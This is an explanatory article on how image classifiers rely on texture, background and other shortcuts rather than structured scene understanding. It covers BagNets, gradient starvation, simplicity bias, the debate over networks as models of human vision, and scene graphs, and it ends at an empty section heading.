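# Quick shape and texture heuristics versus scene understanding in image recognition systems

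## What an image recognizer computes, and what scene understanding would add

Image recognition is the branch of computer vision in which a program takes a photograph and names what is in it, such as "cow", "container ship" or "Siamese cat". Neural networks have dominated the field since 2012. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose constants, called weights, come from training on examples, so nobody writes down the rule it uses to tell a cow from a horse. Researchers disagree about what that rule is. A network might return "cow" because of a patch of hide, a rough four-legged outline or a green field behind the animal. Or it might use something closer to a description of the scene, with separate objects in particular places. Both methods give the same answer on most photographs, so accuracy alone cannot show which one a network uses.

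The example here is a photograph of a brown cow standing on a beach. A child in a red hat stands to the cow's left, as the viewer sees it, and a little nearer the camera. The sea is behind them both.

### From pixels to category scores

A program receives a photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A classifier turns the grid into one score per category and returns the category with the highest score. Most of the research on the subject uses two classifier designs.

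A convolutional network, or CNN, scans an image with small filters. A filter might have a 5-by-5 block of weights for each of the three colors, or 75 weights in all. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. The result is a map of where the image resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge between dark and light. The next layer applies its own filters to those maps, and so on through dozens of layers. Most modern CNNs then average each of the last maps over all positions, which produces a single vector (a list of numbers) for the whole image. A final layer computes each category's score as a weighted sum of those numbers. The averaging preserves how much of each pattern the image contains but loses where it was, except to the extent that earlier layers have built position into the patterns.

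The receptive field of a number inside the network is the part of the original image that can affect it. With 5-by-5 filters, the field is 5 pixels wide after one layer, 9 after two, and 13 after three, and it grows faster if the network shrinks its maps along the way. Late in the network it can cover the entire photograph, but in practice the pixels near its center affect the number much more than the rest. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) showed that influence falls off from the center roughly as a bell curve, and that the pixels with substantial influence fill only a fraction of the receptive field. A number whose receptive field includes both the cow and the child may therefore depend almost entirely on the cow's flank.

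For years, the standard account was that these layers assemble edges into parts and parts into objects. *Rethinking the Image Feature Biases Exhibited by Deep CNN Models* (2021) traces this account to several writers, including the CNN pioneer Yann LeCun. In *Deep Nets*, Yuille and Liu (2018) proposed more modestly that the weights form a dictionary of templates for large and small image patterns, and that the network interpolates well between patterns from its training data but cannot go far beyond them.

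The vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, first cuts an image into square patches. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The network converts each patch into a vector and adds a second vector that represents the patch's position. It also puts an extra vector, the class token, at the start of the sequence and computes the category scores from that token's final state.

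Between input and output the patch vectors pass through attention layers, where each patch draws information from the others. From every patch vector the layer computes three new ones: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The weight that patch *i* gives to patch *j* is

a(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d),

where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors and the sum runs over all patches. The output for patch *i* is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. A layer does this several times in parallel, with different weights, and each parallel copy is an attention head.

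The first layer of a vision transformer can use information from a patch showing a child when it processes a patch showing a cow, however far apart they are. A CNN's small filters do not allow this in its first layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some attention heads attend to most of the image even in the lowest layers, while others attend mainly to nearby patches, much like early convolutions. The position vectors carried no information about the two-dimensional layout of the patches at the start of training. After training, neighboring patches had similar position vectors, and the vectors reflected the rows and columns of the grid.

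Because of that freedom, the first vision transformers needed more training data than CNNs to perform well. When trained only on ImageNet, they were a few percentage points less accurate than CNNs of similar size, and they pulled ahead only with 14 million to 300 million training images. *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) recounts that a 2021 training recipe called DeiT made transformers competitive on ImageNet alone.

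### What training on labels rewards

The usual version of ImageNet contains 1.3 million photographs, each labeled with one of 1,000 categories. During training, the network converts its scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the training program computes a loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability assigned to the correct label. The loss is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.11 when *p* is 0.9. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

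The training loss depends only on how well the system's outputs match the labels. If cows in the training photographs usually stand in fields, a weight that raises the cow score when there is grass will lower the loss, as will a weight tied to the cow's head, so training strengthens both. Such correlations are common. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) points out that most ImageNet photographs labeled "butterfly" also show flowers, and that most labeled "tench", a freshwater fish, show an angler holding it up. Yuille and Liu recall that fish were easy to detect in Caltech101, an older collection, because no other category had water in the background. A decision rule that relies on such a cue and fails when conditions change is called a shortcut.

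Distribution shift, a systematic difference between the images a model trained on and those it later has to classify, exposes shortcuts. Ordinary test images do not, because they come from the same source as the training images and share their regularities. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) used photographs from twenty camera traps, automatic wildlife cameras that stay in one place and so record nearly the same background every time. Recognition systems did well at the locations that had supplied their training images and poorly at new ones. The beach cow comes from the same paper, where a commercial tagging service named cows correctly on pasture but missed or mislabeled them by the sea. Viewpoint can shift too. Yuille and Liu describe a detector whose score for a computer-rendered sofa ranged from 0.1 to the maximum of 1.0 as the camera moved around it.

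### The cues in the picture

The beach photograph contains several kinds of evidence that a classifier could use to decide whether it shows a cow. One is color, here the brown of the hide. Another is texture, the fine surface pattern that repeats across an object and survives when the picture is cut into patches; here it is short hair. Local shape consists of edges, corners and small parts, such as a horn or a hoof, that fit within a small region. Global shape is the overall outline and the arrangement of the parts, which no small region shows. The background is also evidence, and a beach makes a cow less likely.

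Shape, texture or color alone can help a great deal in recognizing an object. In *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*, Ge, Xiao and colleagues cut objects out of their backgrounds and made three reduced versions of each: a depth map with no surface detail (shape), four gray patches from inside the object (texture), and a scrambled image that preserves the colors but destroys the form (color). They trained a separate network on each version and also showed the reduced images to 109 people. For the test, they used three sets of 12 to 17 ImageNet categories, choosing each set because one cue seemed likely to dominate in it.

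| Categories chosen for | Networks: shape | Networks: texture | Networks: color | People: shape | People: texture | People: color |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 90% | 84% | 71% | 90% | 49% | 17% |
| Texture | 64% | 81% | 65% | 33% | 40% | 11% |
| Color | 70% | 73% | 82% | 32% | 20% | 47% |

Random guessing would score under 10%, so the networks performed far above chance even with the least useful cue for a set of categories. People were much less accurate than the networks when using texture or color, but the comparison favors the networks because they had trained on the same kind of reduced images. The most useful cue also depends on the categories. For example, a zebra differs from a horse mainly in texture and from a car with zebra stripes mainly in shape.

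Image recognizers can use shape as a shortcut, just as they can use texture. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) report an example in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. For each of ten ImageNet categories, they found the 5% of these frequencies that mattered most to a network's decision, then filtered all the test images to keep only those frequencies. They had trained one network on images with substituted textures to push it toward using shape. With only the "Siamese cat" frequencies left, it still recognized 98% of the Siamese cats, but it also gave that label to 55% of the images from the other nine categories. Wang and colleagues class this as a shape-based shortcut. Similarly, a network can use the coarse outline of a level back and four supports as a sign of a cow without any record of which support is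 a foreleg, even though a table has the same outline.

The simplest possible classifier adds up the cues. Suppose the hide contributes 3 points to the cow score, the horns and muzzle 2, the outline 1, and the sand and sea −4. The total is only 2, so the classifier may label the photograph as an animal more common on beaches. In a meadow, where the grass contributes +4, the same cow would score 10. The numbers are invented, but the addition is fairly realistic. Kirichenko and colleagues tested classifiers on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and found that the score for a combined image was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

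### What a scene graph records

Mirroring the photograph, so that the child stands on the right, does not change the cue total, and moving the red hat from the child to the cow hardly changes it. This helps the recognizer name the cow, but it also means that the total cannot be used to answer questions about how the scene is arranged.

A structured scene representation lists the separate objects in an image, their attributes, the relations between them and their layout in depth. The usual format is the scene graph, which Johnson, Krishna and colleagues defined in *Image Retrieval using Scene Graphs* as a pair G = (O, E). O is the set of objects, each with a class and a set of attributes, and E is a set of triples of the form (object, relationship, object). Grounding then ties each object to a rectangle in the image. For the beach photograph, O contains a cow (brown, standing), a child (small),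 a hat (red), the sand and the sea. E contains left_of(child, cow), wears(child, hat), stands_on(cow, sand), behind(sea, cow) and in_front_of(child, cow).

The order inside a triple matters. In *Visual Genome*, Krishna, Zhu and colleagues (2016) give the example of a dog chasing a man and a man chasing a dog, two scenes with the same objects and verb. Their dataset has graphs for about 108,000 photographs, with an average of 21 objects and 18 relationships per photograph.

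Either the cue total or the scene graph is enough to answer "Is there a cow?", but the graph is needed to answer "Which side of the cow is the child on?", "Who is wearing the hat?" or "Which of the two is nearer the camera?" The graph is somewhat less suited to the last question, because its rectangles are flat and it records depth only through words such as "behind". Working out how far the child is from the cow would also require a distance for each object.

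A scene graph is a format for results and doesn't specify how a program arrives at them. A program could fill in stands_on(cow, grass) from the word "cow" alone and be right most of the time. A network also doesn't have to store anything that looks like a graph. Some researchers build in slots, which are vectors meant to hold one object each, while others expect ordinary patch vectors to contain the same information after broad enough training.

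### What the vectors contain and what the answer uses

A category score is also a poor guide to what the network encodes about an image. The encoder consists of the layers that turn the image into vectors, and the final layer uses only the information in those vectors that helps it choose among its categories. The vectors could record that the child is on the left even though no score depends on it.

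Kirichenko and colleagues trained a CNN to tell landbirds from waterbirds on images in which the background always matched the bird. In the test set, its accuracy was 38.4% on the combination of bird and background where it did worst. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain gray, the same network reached 94%, against 95.5% for a network trained on gray backgrounds from the start. The encoder had represented the birds almost perfectly, but the final layer relied largely on the background. Retraining only that layer, on a small set of images in which background and bird were unrelated, recovered much of the lost accuracy. These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, but the pattern also appeared without pretraining on simpler test images. It did not hold in the hardest case, where a very easy cue predicted the label perfectly and the intended cue was much more complex.

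Researchers usually study this kind of question with a probe, a small model trained to read some fact from a frozen network's vectors. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, probed CNNs for the color, shape and texture of simple figures. Training a network to classify by one of these features made that feature easier to read out and the other two harder, though probes still recovered them above chance. But probes also recovered all three well above chance from untrained networks with random weights. A successful probe therefore does not show that training put the information there, or that the network relies on it. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), which probes averaged patch vectors, warns that a failed probe, with a result near chance, shows only that this probe recovered little, and the information may still be present.

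To find out whether a network uses the information a probe can read, researchers have to change the vectors and see how the answer changes. Two studies from 2026 did this with vision-language models, which join an image encoder to a language model and answer in text, and they got different results. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to count black stones on a Go board, using training images with at most 49 stones. Above 49, the model's answers were always wrong, but a probe on the encoder recovered the true number up to 120. Within the training range, masking the vectors of one to five stones lowered the model's answer by exactly the number masked, so the answer depended on the information the probe was reading.

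Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, asked larger models to match a marked squiggle in one image to its exact copy among four in another. One of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, chose correctly 41% of the time, while a probe at the position where the model produces its answer identified the correct match 64% of the time. Deleting the signal that the probe was reading, or amplifying it up to fourfold in a separate run, changed the model's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Information about the correct match was therefore present at that point in the network, but the model's answer did not depend on it there.

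## The view that classifiers succeed by shortcuts

On one view, image recognition networks get much of their accuracy from shortcuts, so a correct label is weak evidence that a network has represented the labeled object. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues gave the standard statement of this view in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They argued that many failures researchers had treated separately, including the failure to recognize cows on beaches, have a common cause: a network learns whichever cue separates the training categories most easily. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues extended the argument to psychology in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023). They hold that networks recognize objects differently from people, even when both are equally accurate, and that the usual comparisons between networks and brains do not detect the difference. Neither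 group claims that networks could never learn a better way to recognize objects.

### Which decision rules count as shortcuts

A decision rule is the procedure a classifier uses to label an image. Geirhos and colleagues sort these rules by the tests they pass. Some rules fail even on the training images. Others fit the training images but fail on new images from the same source, which is overfitting. A shortcut passes both tests and fails only under distribution shift, where the rule the designers intended would still work.

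In a toy experiment, researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons. Every star in the training images was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but no better than random guessing when stars and moons appeared in other positions. The training images could be classified by the object's shape, its location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network had learned to use location, and nothing in the training images indicated that the researchers intended it to use shape.

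The shortcut also depended on the network being fully connected, with separate weights for each pixel. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere, could not have learned it. Geirhos and colleagues say that the architecture, the training data, the loss and the method of adjusting the weights together determine which rule is easiest to learn.

Whether a rule is a shortcut also depends on what people want from the classifier. A program that sorts fabrics should use texture, but relying on texture can be a fault in a program that recognizes animals. A network that uses a shortcut still generalizes, but to images its designers would not have chosen. Geirhos and colleagues describe an abstract pattern that standard networks label "guitar" with high certainty, presumably because it contains curves or string-like lines that were enough to identify guitars in the training set.

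Geirhos and colleagues take their rule for interpreting results from animal psychology. In 1903 the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed that nobody should explain an animal's behavior by a higher mental process if a lower one would do. They illustrate the point with rats that seemed to distinguish fine shades of color in a maze, despite their poor color vision, but were smelling the different paints. They argue that if a shortcut is enough to explain a network's results, researchers should likewise not credit the network with a high-level ability such as understanding a scene. This rule sets the burden of proof, but researchers need experiments to establish that a particular network uses a shortcut.

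### BagNets: recognition without layout

One such experiment measured how accurately a classifier can label ImageNet images without information about how the parts of each image are arranged. Brendel and Bethge (2019) ran it with a family of networks called BagNets, which they introduced in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. The name refers to the bag of features, an older technique that counted how often each of a set of small visual patterns occurred in an image and ignored where they occurred. Before deep learning, the best systems of this kind had reached 75% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, meaning that the correct label was among the five highest-scoring labels for 75% of images.

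A BagNet classifies an image in four steps:

1. It divides the image into small overlapping square patches. Brendel and Bethge tried patches 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide, in images 224 pixels wide.
2. It turns each patch into a vector of 2,048 numbers, using only the pixels inside that patch. The network that does this is ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer CNN, with most of its 3-by-3 filters replaced by 1-by-1 filters so that the receptive field stays small.
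3. A single linear classifier, the same for every patch, gives the patch a score for each of the 1,000 categories.
4. The BagNet averages these scores over all patches, and the category with the highest average wins.

In symbols, the score for category *c* is

S_c = (1/N) Σ_p w_c · f(x_p),

where *N* is the number of patches, f(x_p) is the vector for patch *p* and w_c holds the classifier's weights for the category. Neither the position of a patch nor the content of any distant patch enters the formula. For the beach photograph, a patch with the cow's muzzle would raise the cow score by the same amount wherever it lay. Brendel and Bethge point out that, for a model of this kind, five unconnected wheels are better evidence of a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of one.

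With 17-pixel patches, each covering about 0.6% of the image, BagNets reached 80.5% top-5 accuracy, equal to AlexNet, the breakthrough network of 2012. With 33-pixel patches, about 2% of the image, they reached 87.6%, compared with 90.1% for VGG-16, a widely used ordinary CNN. The highest-scoring patches explain some of this success. Flamingos were recognizable by their beaks, and the tench by the angler's fingers against a greenish background. The same patches also explain many errors. For example, T-shirts with writing on them resembled book jackets. A 33-pixel patch can hold a beak or an eye, so BagNets use local shape as well as texture, but they have no access to global shape.

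The experiment shows that ImageNet labels are largely predictable from small pieces of the image, so high accuracy on ImageNet is not evidence that a network represents layout. But a BagNet's accuracy cannot show whether ordinary networks, which can combine distant regions, do so. Brendel and Bethge therefore ran further tests on four CNNs trained on ImageNet.

One of these tests used an algorithm that scrambles an image while preserving the statistics of its local patterns. VGG-16 still reached 79.4% accuracy on scrambled images that people found much harder than the originals. The algorithm does not work for the newer ResNet and DenseNet designs, so this result covers only VGG-16. Another test covered up separate parts of an image, first one at a time and then together. In a BagNet, covering the parts together changes the score by the sum of their individual effects, provided the parts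 are far enough apart. VGG-16 came close to this for parts more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks deviated more from it.

They also covered the 100 small squares, together about an eighth of the image, that a BagNet with 17-pixel patches ranked as most important. The average probability that each network gave to its leading category fell to 0.15 for VGG-16, 0.26 for ResNet-50, 0.33 for DenseNet-169 and 0.37 for ResNet-152. Covering squares chosen by methods that inspect the tested network lowered the probability less. BagNets and ordinary CNNs thus depend on many of the same places in an image. But of the four networks, only VGG-16 behaves much like a bag of features. Brendel and Bethge's suggestion that deep networks improved on the older systems mostly through better tuning, without a different strategy, fits VGG-16 better than the other three.

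### A worked example with two features

A network that could use a scene's layout or an animal's form may still learn to rely on other features. A classifier with only two features can show how this happens and when further training corrects it.

Suppose the task is to tell cows, with the label y = +1, from camels, with the label y = −1. The shortcut feature *s* describes the background and is +3 for grass and −3 for sand. It agrees with the label in 95% of the training images. The true feature *t* describes the animal's form. It is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and it always agrees with the label. The difference in size means that the background produces a stronger signal than the form does. The classifier computes a score

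z = w_s·s + w_t·t

and answers "cow" if the score is positive and "camel" if it is negative. The loss for an image is log(1 + exp(−y·z)), which is the usual −log *p* written for two categories. Each training step then adds to the weights (w_s, w_t) the average, over all the training images, of

η · e · y · (s, t), with e = 1 / (1 + exp(y·z)).

Here *e* is the probability that the classifier currently assigns to the wrong label, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size.

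Both weights start at zero, so *e* is 1/2 for every image. The average of y·s is 3 × 0.95 − 3 × 0.05 = 2.7, and the average of y·t is 1, so after one step the weights are in the ratio 2.7 to 1. A cow on sand has s = −3 and t = +1. Its score is proportional to 2.7 × (−3) + 1 × 1 = −7.1, and the classifier labels it "camel". The classifier gets every image with conflicting features wrong, but its accuracy is still 95% because only 5% of images have this conflict.

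The cause is the size of the shortcut feature. If *s* were also of size 1, the weights after one step would be in the ratio 0.9 to 1, and the classifier would already get the conflicting images right. But *s* only has to be larger than about 1.05 for the classifier to get them wrong after the first step.

With more training, the classifier recovers. At a learning rate of 0.1, it starts labeling a cow on sand correctly after a little over 200 steps, when w_t exceeds 3w_s. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier theorem that explains the long-run behavior. If a linear boundary can separate the training data, this kind of training converges to the maximum-margin solution, the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest training example. This solution has the smallest weights that make y·z at least 1 for every training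 image. The images where the features agree require 3w_s + w_t ≥ 1, and the conflicting ones require −3w_s + w_t ≥ 1. The smallest weights that satisfy both conditions are (0, 1), which give the shortcut no weight. In actual training, w_s levels off near 0.49 while w_t keeps growing, so the background's share of the score shrinks toward zero.

This recovery depends entirely on the 5% of images in which background and animal conflict. If the shortcut always agrees with the label, only the condition 3w_s + w_t ≥ 1 remains, and the smallest weights that satisfy it are (0.3, 0.1). A cow on sand then scores 0.3 × (−3) + 0.1 = −0.8 and is misclassified. Longer training or more images of the same kind would not correct the error, because every step moves the weights in the same 3-to-1 direction.

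### Gradient starvation

The recovery in the example is slow because each image contributes to a training step in proportion to *e*, the probability the model assigns to the wrong label. Once the background has made most images easy to classify, *e* is small for them, and they contribute little to the weight of any other feature. The same happens in large networks. In the example, w_t grows by 0.05 in the first step and by only 0.016 in the tenth. Without the background feature, it would still grow by 0.040 in the tenth step.

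*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. The gradient determines each change in the network's weights. The paper analyzes a category in which one feature appears in every image and another in only some. The frequent feature takes up the gradient, so the network learns the rarer one more slowly.

Starvation can also stop a network from learning a feature at all, as *Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows with points on a plane. A network with 500 hidden units had to separate two groups of points. In one arrangement, no straight line could separate them, and the network used both the horizontal and the vertical coordinate. Shifting the points slightly made them separable by horizontal position alone. The network then ignored the vertical coordinate, although a curved boundary using both would have matched the layout of the points better. This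 did not change with longer training, a different optimizer, a different architecture or several standard forms of regularization (methods that discourage overfitting).

### Simplicity bias

In the cow and camel example, the true feature is weaker than the shortcut but no more complicated, since a straight boundary can use either. But the form of a real animal is a far more complicated function of the pixels than the color of the ground. Shah and colleagues studied the effect of such differences in complexity. They measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to classify perfectly with that feature alone. A feature that is negative for one category and positive for the other needs one piece. If the categories alternate in five bands along the feature's range, it needs four.

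They then trained networks on data with one simple feature and many complex ones, each sufficient by itself to predict the label. To find out which features a network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, so that it no longer carried information about the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the complex features at once changed neither accuracy nor confidence, even with 249 of them. When the simple feature was missing from the data, the networks reached 100% accuracy, so they were capable of learning the complex ones.

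The result also held for images. Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard CNNs learned to read the digit and ignored the photograph completely. Yet one of them, GoogLeNet, told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer. In their setting, the weight on a simple feature ends up larger than the weight on an equally predictive complex one by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs.

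The sharpest contrast with the two-feature example comes from a test in which the simple feature carried no information in 10% of cases, so a network that used it alone could reach at most 95% accuracy. The other features, with seven bands each, predicted the label perfectly. Networks of six different sizes nevertheless relied only on the simple feature and scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data. Their accuracy on the training data was 98% or higher. They had apparently memorized most of the training examples that the simple feature could not settle, so training no longer pushed them to learn the other features. A linear classifier eventually stops relying on a shortcut that is right 95% of the time, but an extensive search over training settings found none that made these networks do so. Two common remedies, combining several networks and adversarial training (in which the network also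 trains on images altered to deceive it), also failed to remove the shortcut on these datasets.

It is less certain how far this carries over to ordinary photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that the early demonstrations used partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a "feature". Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that the shortcuts in real datasets are the simple features. Complete insensitivity to the complex cue, as in the digit experiment, is probably an extreme case, since the encoders in Kirichenko and colleagues' bird classifiers still represented the birds.

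### How reliable a cue is early in training

In the two-feature example, the first step depends on how often the shortcut agrees with the label. If it agreed only half the time, the average of y·s would be zero and the shortcut would gain no weight. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea on images by controlling how reliable a texture is early in training.

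Each of Park and colleagues' images has an object label and a texture label, which match with probability *p* during training. With ten categories, a match rate of 10% is chance, so the texture gives no information about the object. At 75% it gives about 1.7 bits, and at 100% it gives the full 3.3 bits needed to identify the category. The main test uses conflict images, where the texture belongs to a different category from the object. Park and colleagues report how often a classifier's output matches the object label and how often it matches the texture label.

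The simplest task had four shapes and four textures, with shape as the correct answer. A small CNN trained from the start on textures that strongly matched the shapes got 89% of ordinary test images right, but only 6% of conflict images, in which shape and texture disagreed. When the same network trained on random textures first and matched ones later, it got 88% of ordinary images and 81% of conflict images right. The problem is not confined to CNNs, since a small vision transformer also learned the shortcut, getting 100% of ordinary images and 4% of conflict images right.

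The order of training mattered for handwritten digits too. Park and colleagues drew the strokes of each digit with a texture, varied the match rate in a first phase, and then trained for one epoch (one pass through the training images) with textures that strongly favored the shortcut. After that epoch, a small CNN first trained at a 25% match rate still classified 63% of the conflict digits correctly, compared with 3% when the first phase used a 100% match rate. A small attention-based network classified 95% and 48% correctly under the same two conditions.

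They then laid a semi-transparent texture over each picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. In one version, they left pretrained encoders unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on their output. Averaged over raw pixels and the output of six pretrained encoders, accuracy on conflict images was 57% at a match rate of 10%, 45% at 75% and 11% at 100%. The encoders were identical in all conditions, so the differences arose entirely in the linear classifier.

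Degrading the training images did not improve accuracy on conflict images the way making the texture unreliable did. Park and colleagues trained classifiers on degraded images in which the texture still always matched the object, and accuracy on conflict images was 6%. Poor general accuracy does not explain this result. With one vision transformer as the encoder, the classifier trained on degraded images and the one trained at a match rate of 50% both scored 89% on ordinary test images, but they scored 4% and 73%, respectively, on conflict images.

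In the other version, two CNNs were trained from start to finish on CIFAR-10, first at various match rates and then on images whose textures strongly favored the shortcut. The table shows how they classified conflict images.

| Early match rate | Object named, before second phase | Texture named, before second phase | Object named, after one epoch | Texture named, after one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
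| 10% | 30.5% | 6.8% | 4.7% | 82.7% |
| 25% | 24.3% | 29.0% | 1.7% | 94.1% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 55.8% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 74.7% | 0.2% | 99.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The early match rate determined which rule the networks had learned by the end of the first phase, but one epoch of the second phase erased most of the difference. After 48 epochs, all the networks classified by texture every time. Park and colleagues conclude that reliable textures must be kept out of the training data throughout, including any later fine-tuning. Even the best of these networks named the object in fewer than a third of the conflict images, so they had little correct behavior to preserve. The digit networks had more at the start and kept more of it.

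The linear classifier from the cow and camel example can lose a good rule in the same way. Suppose it has learned the weights (0, 2) from images with uninformative backgrounds. If it then trains on images whose backgrounds always agree with the label, each step adds to the weights in the ratio 3 to 1. Once the weights pass (0.75, 2.25), it mislabels a cow on sand again. At a learning rate of 0.1, this takes fewer than 100 steps.

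### Networks as models of human vision

Bowers and colleagues argue that if networks reach the right labels by different means than people do, they may be poor models of human vision, however accurate they are. They object mainly to how researchers compare networks with people and monkeys. Researchers usually show the same large set of images to the networks and the living subjects, then measure how well activity in the network predicts activity in the brain, or how well the network's errors predict human errors. Brain-Score, a public ranking that included more than 200 networks at the time, combines several such measures. Bowers and colleagues reply that accurate prediction doesn't show that two systems work alike, since a digital clock perfectly predicts the reading of a mechanical clock despite having a completely different mechanism.

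They support the point with experiments from their own group. In one, each photograph contained a single pixel whose position depended on the category. Networks classified by the pixel instead of the objects, even when people could hardly see it. Another experiment compared a network that classified by added patches of pixels with recordings from the part of the monkey brain that responds to objects. For some placements of the patches, the network matched the recordings as well as one trained on unaltered photographs. A network can therefore score well on such a comparison while relying on a crude shortcut.

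Bowers and colleagues want researchers to rely instead on controlled experiments that change one property of an image at a time. They list many experiments in which networks and people differ, including some in which networks often follow texture where people follow shape. In another, people find a small offset between two vertical lines harder to see when a square surrounds the lines, but easier again when more squares are added beside the first, presumably because they group the squares together. Standard networks do not show this improvement.

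Another experiment used unfamiliar figures that people and networks could sort either by shape or by a different cue, such as the color of one segment. People sorted by shape and could not learn some of the other cues. Networks preferred the other cues, including a network that had first learned to rely on shape and then had the first 49 of its 50 layers frozen. Bowers and colleagues infer that different training histories do not explain the difference between networks and people. This inference is open to doubt, because the last layer could still learn from figures in which the other cue was just as predictive as shape. In Park and colleagues' classifiers, the final layer readily adopted such a cue, whatever the encoder below it had learned.

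The journal published the article together with replies from other researchers. *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos, 2023) makes the main counterargument. Two of the three had also written the 2020 account of shortcut learning. They accept that networks rely too much on local features, but they regard every such difference from human vision as a "snapshot in time" and see no evidence that better architectures and training could not remove at least some of them. They note that by 2023 some networks matched or outperformed people on many kinds of distorted image, and some had a preference for shape similar to that of humans. Most networks had been trained only to label still photographs, so they are not surprised that networks fail unrelated psychological tests. They add that the older psychological models that explain some of those tests cannot take a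 photograph as input.

In their response, Bowers and colleagues deny having said that researchers should abandon neural networks. Their article had listed further work on standard networks, with changes to architecture and training, as one of four approaches worth pursuing. But they reject the idea that a model must be able to process photographs to deserve attention. They think a model should be judged by whether it explains experimental results, and they regard the confidence that today's networks will eventually do so as a matter of faith.

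The improvements that Wichmann and colleagues cite did not extend to every measure. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (Linsley and Serre, 2023), another of the published replies, describes ClickMe, an online game in which people marked the parts of an image that helped them recognize the object. In images covering about a quarter of ImageNet, people marked features such as the faces of animals and the wheels and headlights of cars. In an image of a hare, people focused almost only on the head, while a vision transformer used the surrounding grass. Across many networks, agreement with the human markings had begun to fall as ImageNet accuracy rose. Greater accuracy on the same labels evidently does not bring a network closer to using the cues that people use.

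Linsley and Serre reversed the trend by adding the human markings to the training of existing networks, which greatly improved the agreement. They therefore blame the training data and objective more than the architecture. Bowers and colleagues also favor experiments with new training data, but they expect that some human abilities, such as representing how the parts of an object relate to one another, may require major changes to the architecture.

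## The view that scene structure has to be built in

Bowers and colleagues suggest that networks may need a different architecture to represent how parts relate to one another. They draw on the old idea that seeing means recovering a description of the scene from the image. On this view, a vision system needs separate places to store objects, parts and relations, and training on category labels will not create them.

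### Vision as the recovery of a scene

David Marr gave the classic statement of this view in *Vision* (1982). Marr proposed that the visual system builds a series of descriptions. It marks edges and other changes in brightness, then works out the distance and slant of each visible surface relative to the viewer, and finally describes each object as a solid shape in coordinates fixed to the object. In the final description, a cow might be a large cylinder with smaller ones attached for the head and legs, whether the viewer saw it from the front or the side.

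In 1987 the psychologist Irving Biederman turned the idea into a theory of how people name objects, called recognition by components. In this theory, an object is a particular arrangement of a few geons, which come from a small set of simple volumes such as bricks, cones and cylinders. A mug and a bucket can have the same two geons and differ only in where the handle is attached. *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias in Early Noun Learning* gives the example of kitchen chairs and overstuffed chairs, which look different but have the same core structure of seat and back.

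Geons are useful because some properties of their edges stay the same when the viewpoint changes. For instance, two edges that meet at a corner still meet when the viewer moves. In *Sensitivity to Nonaccidental Configurations of Two-Line Stimuli*, Kubilius, Sleurs and Wagemans (2017) found that people shown simple two-line figures spotted the odd one out faster when it differed in such a property. People are apparently sensitive to these properties even when there is no object to recognize.

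A third line of work, analysis by synthesis, treats recognition as guessing and checking. The system has a model of how scenes produce images, and it looks for the scene *S* that best accounts for the image *I*. In terms of probability,

P(S | I) ∝ P(I | S) · P(S),

where P(S) is how plausible the scene is in general and P(I | S) is how likely that scene is to produce this image. Suppose the child on the beach stands in front of one of the cow's legs. A classifier that adds up cues loses the points for the missing leg. In analysis by synthesis, a scene with a four-legged cow behind a child predicts exactly this image, so the missing leg does not count against the cow. Researchers call this explaining away.

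Yuille and Liu cite a 2017 system that used this method to read CAPTCHAs, the distorted and overlapping letters that websites use to block automated programs. Detectors for parts of letters proposed candidates, and a second stage kept only those that fitted a consistent reading of the whole image. Ordinary deep networks did much worse on these images.

### More scenes than any dataset can hold

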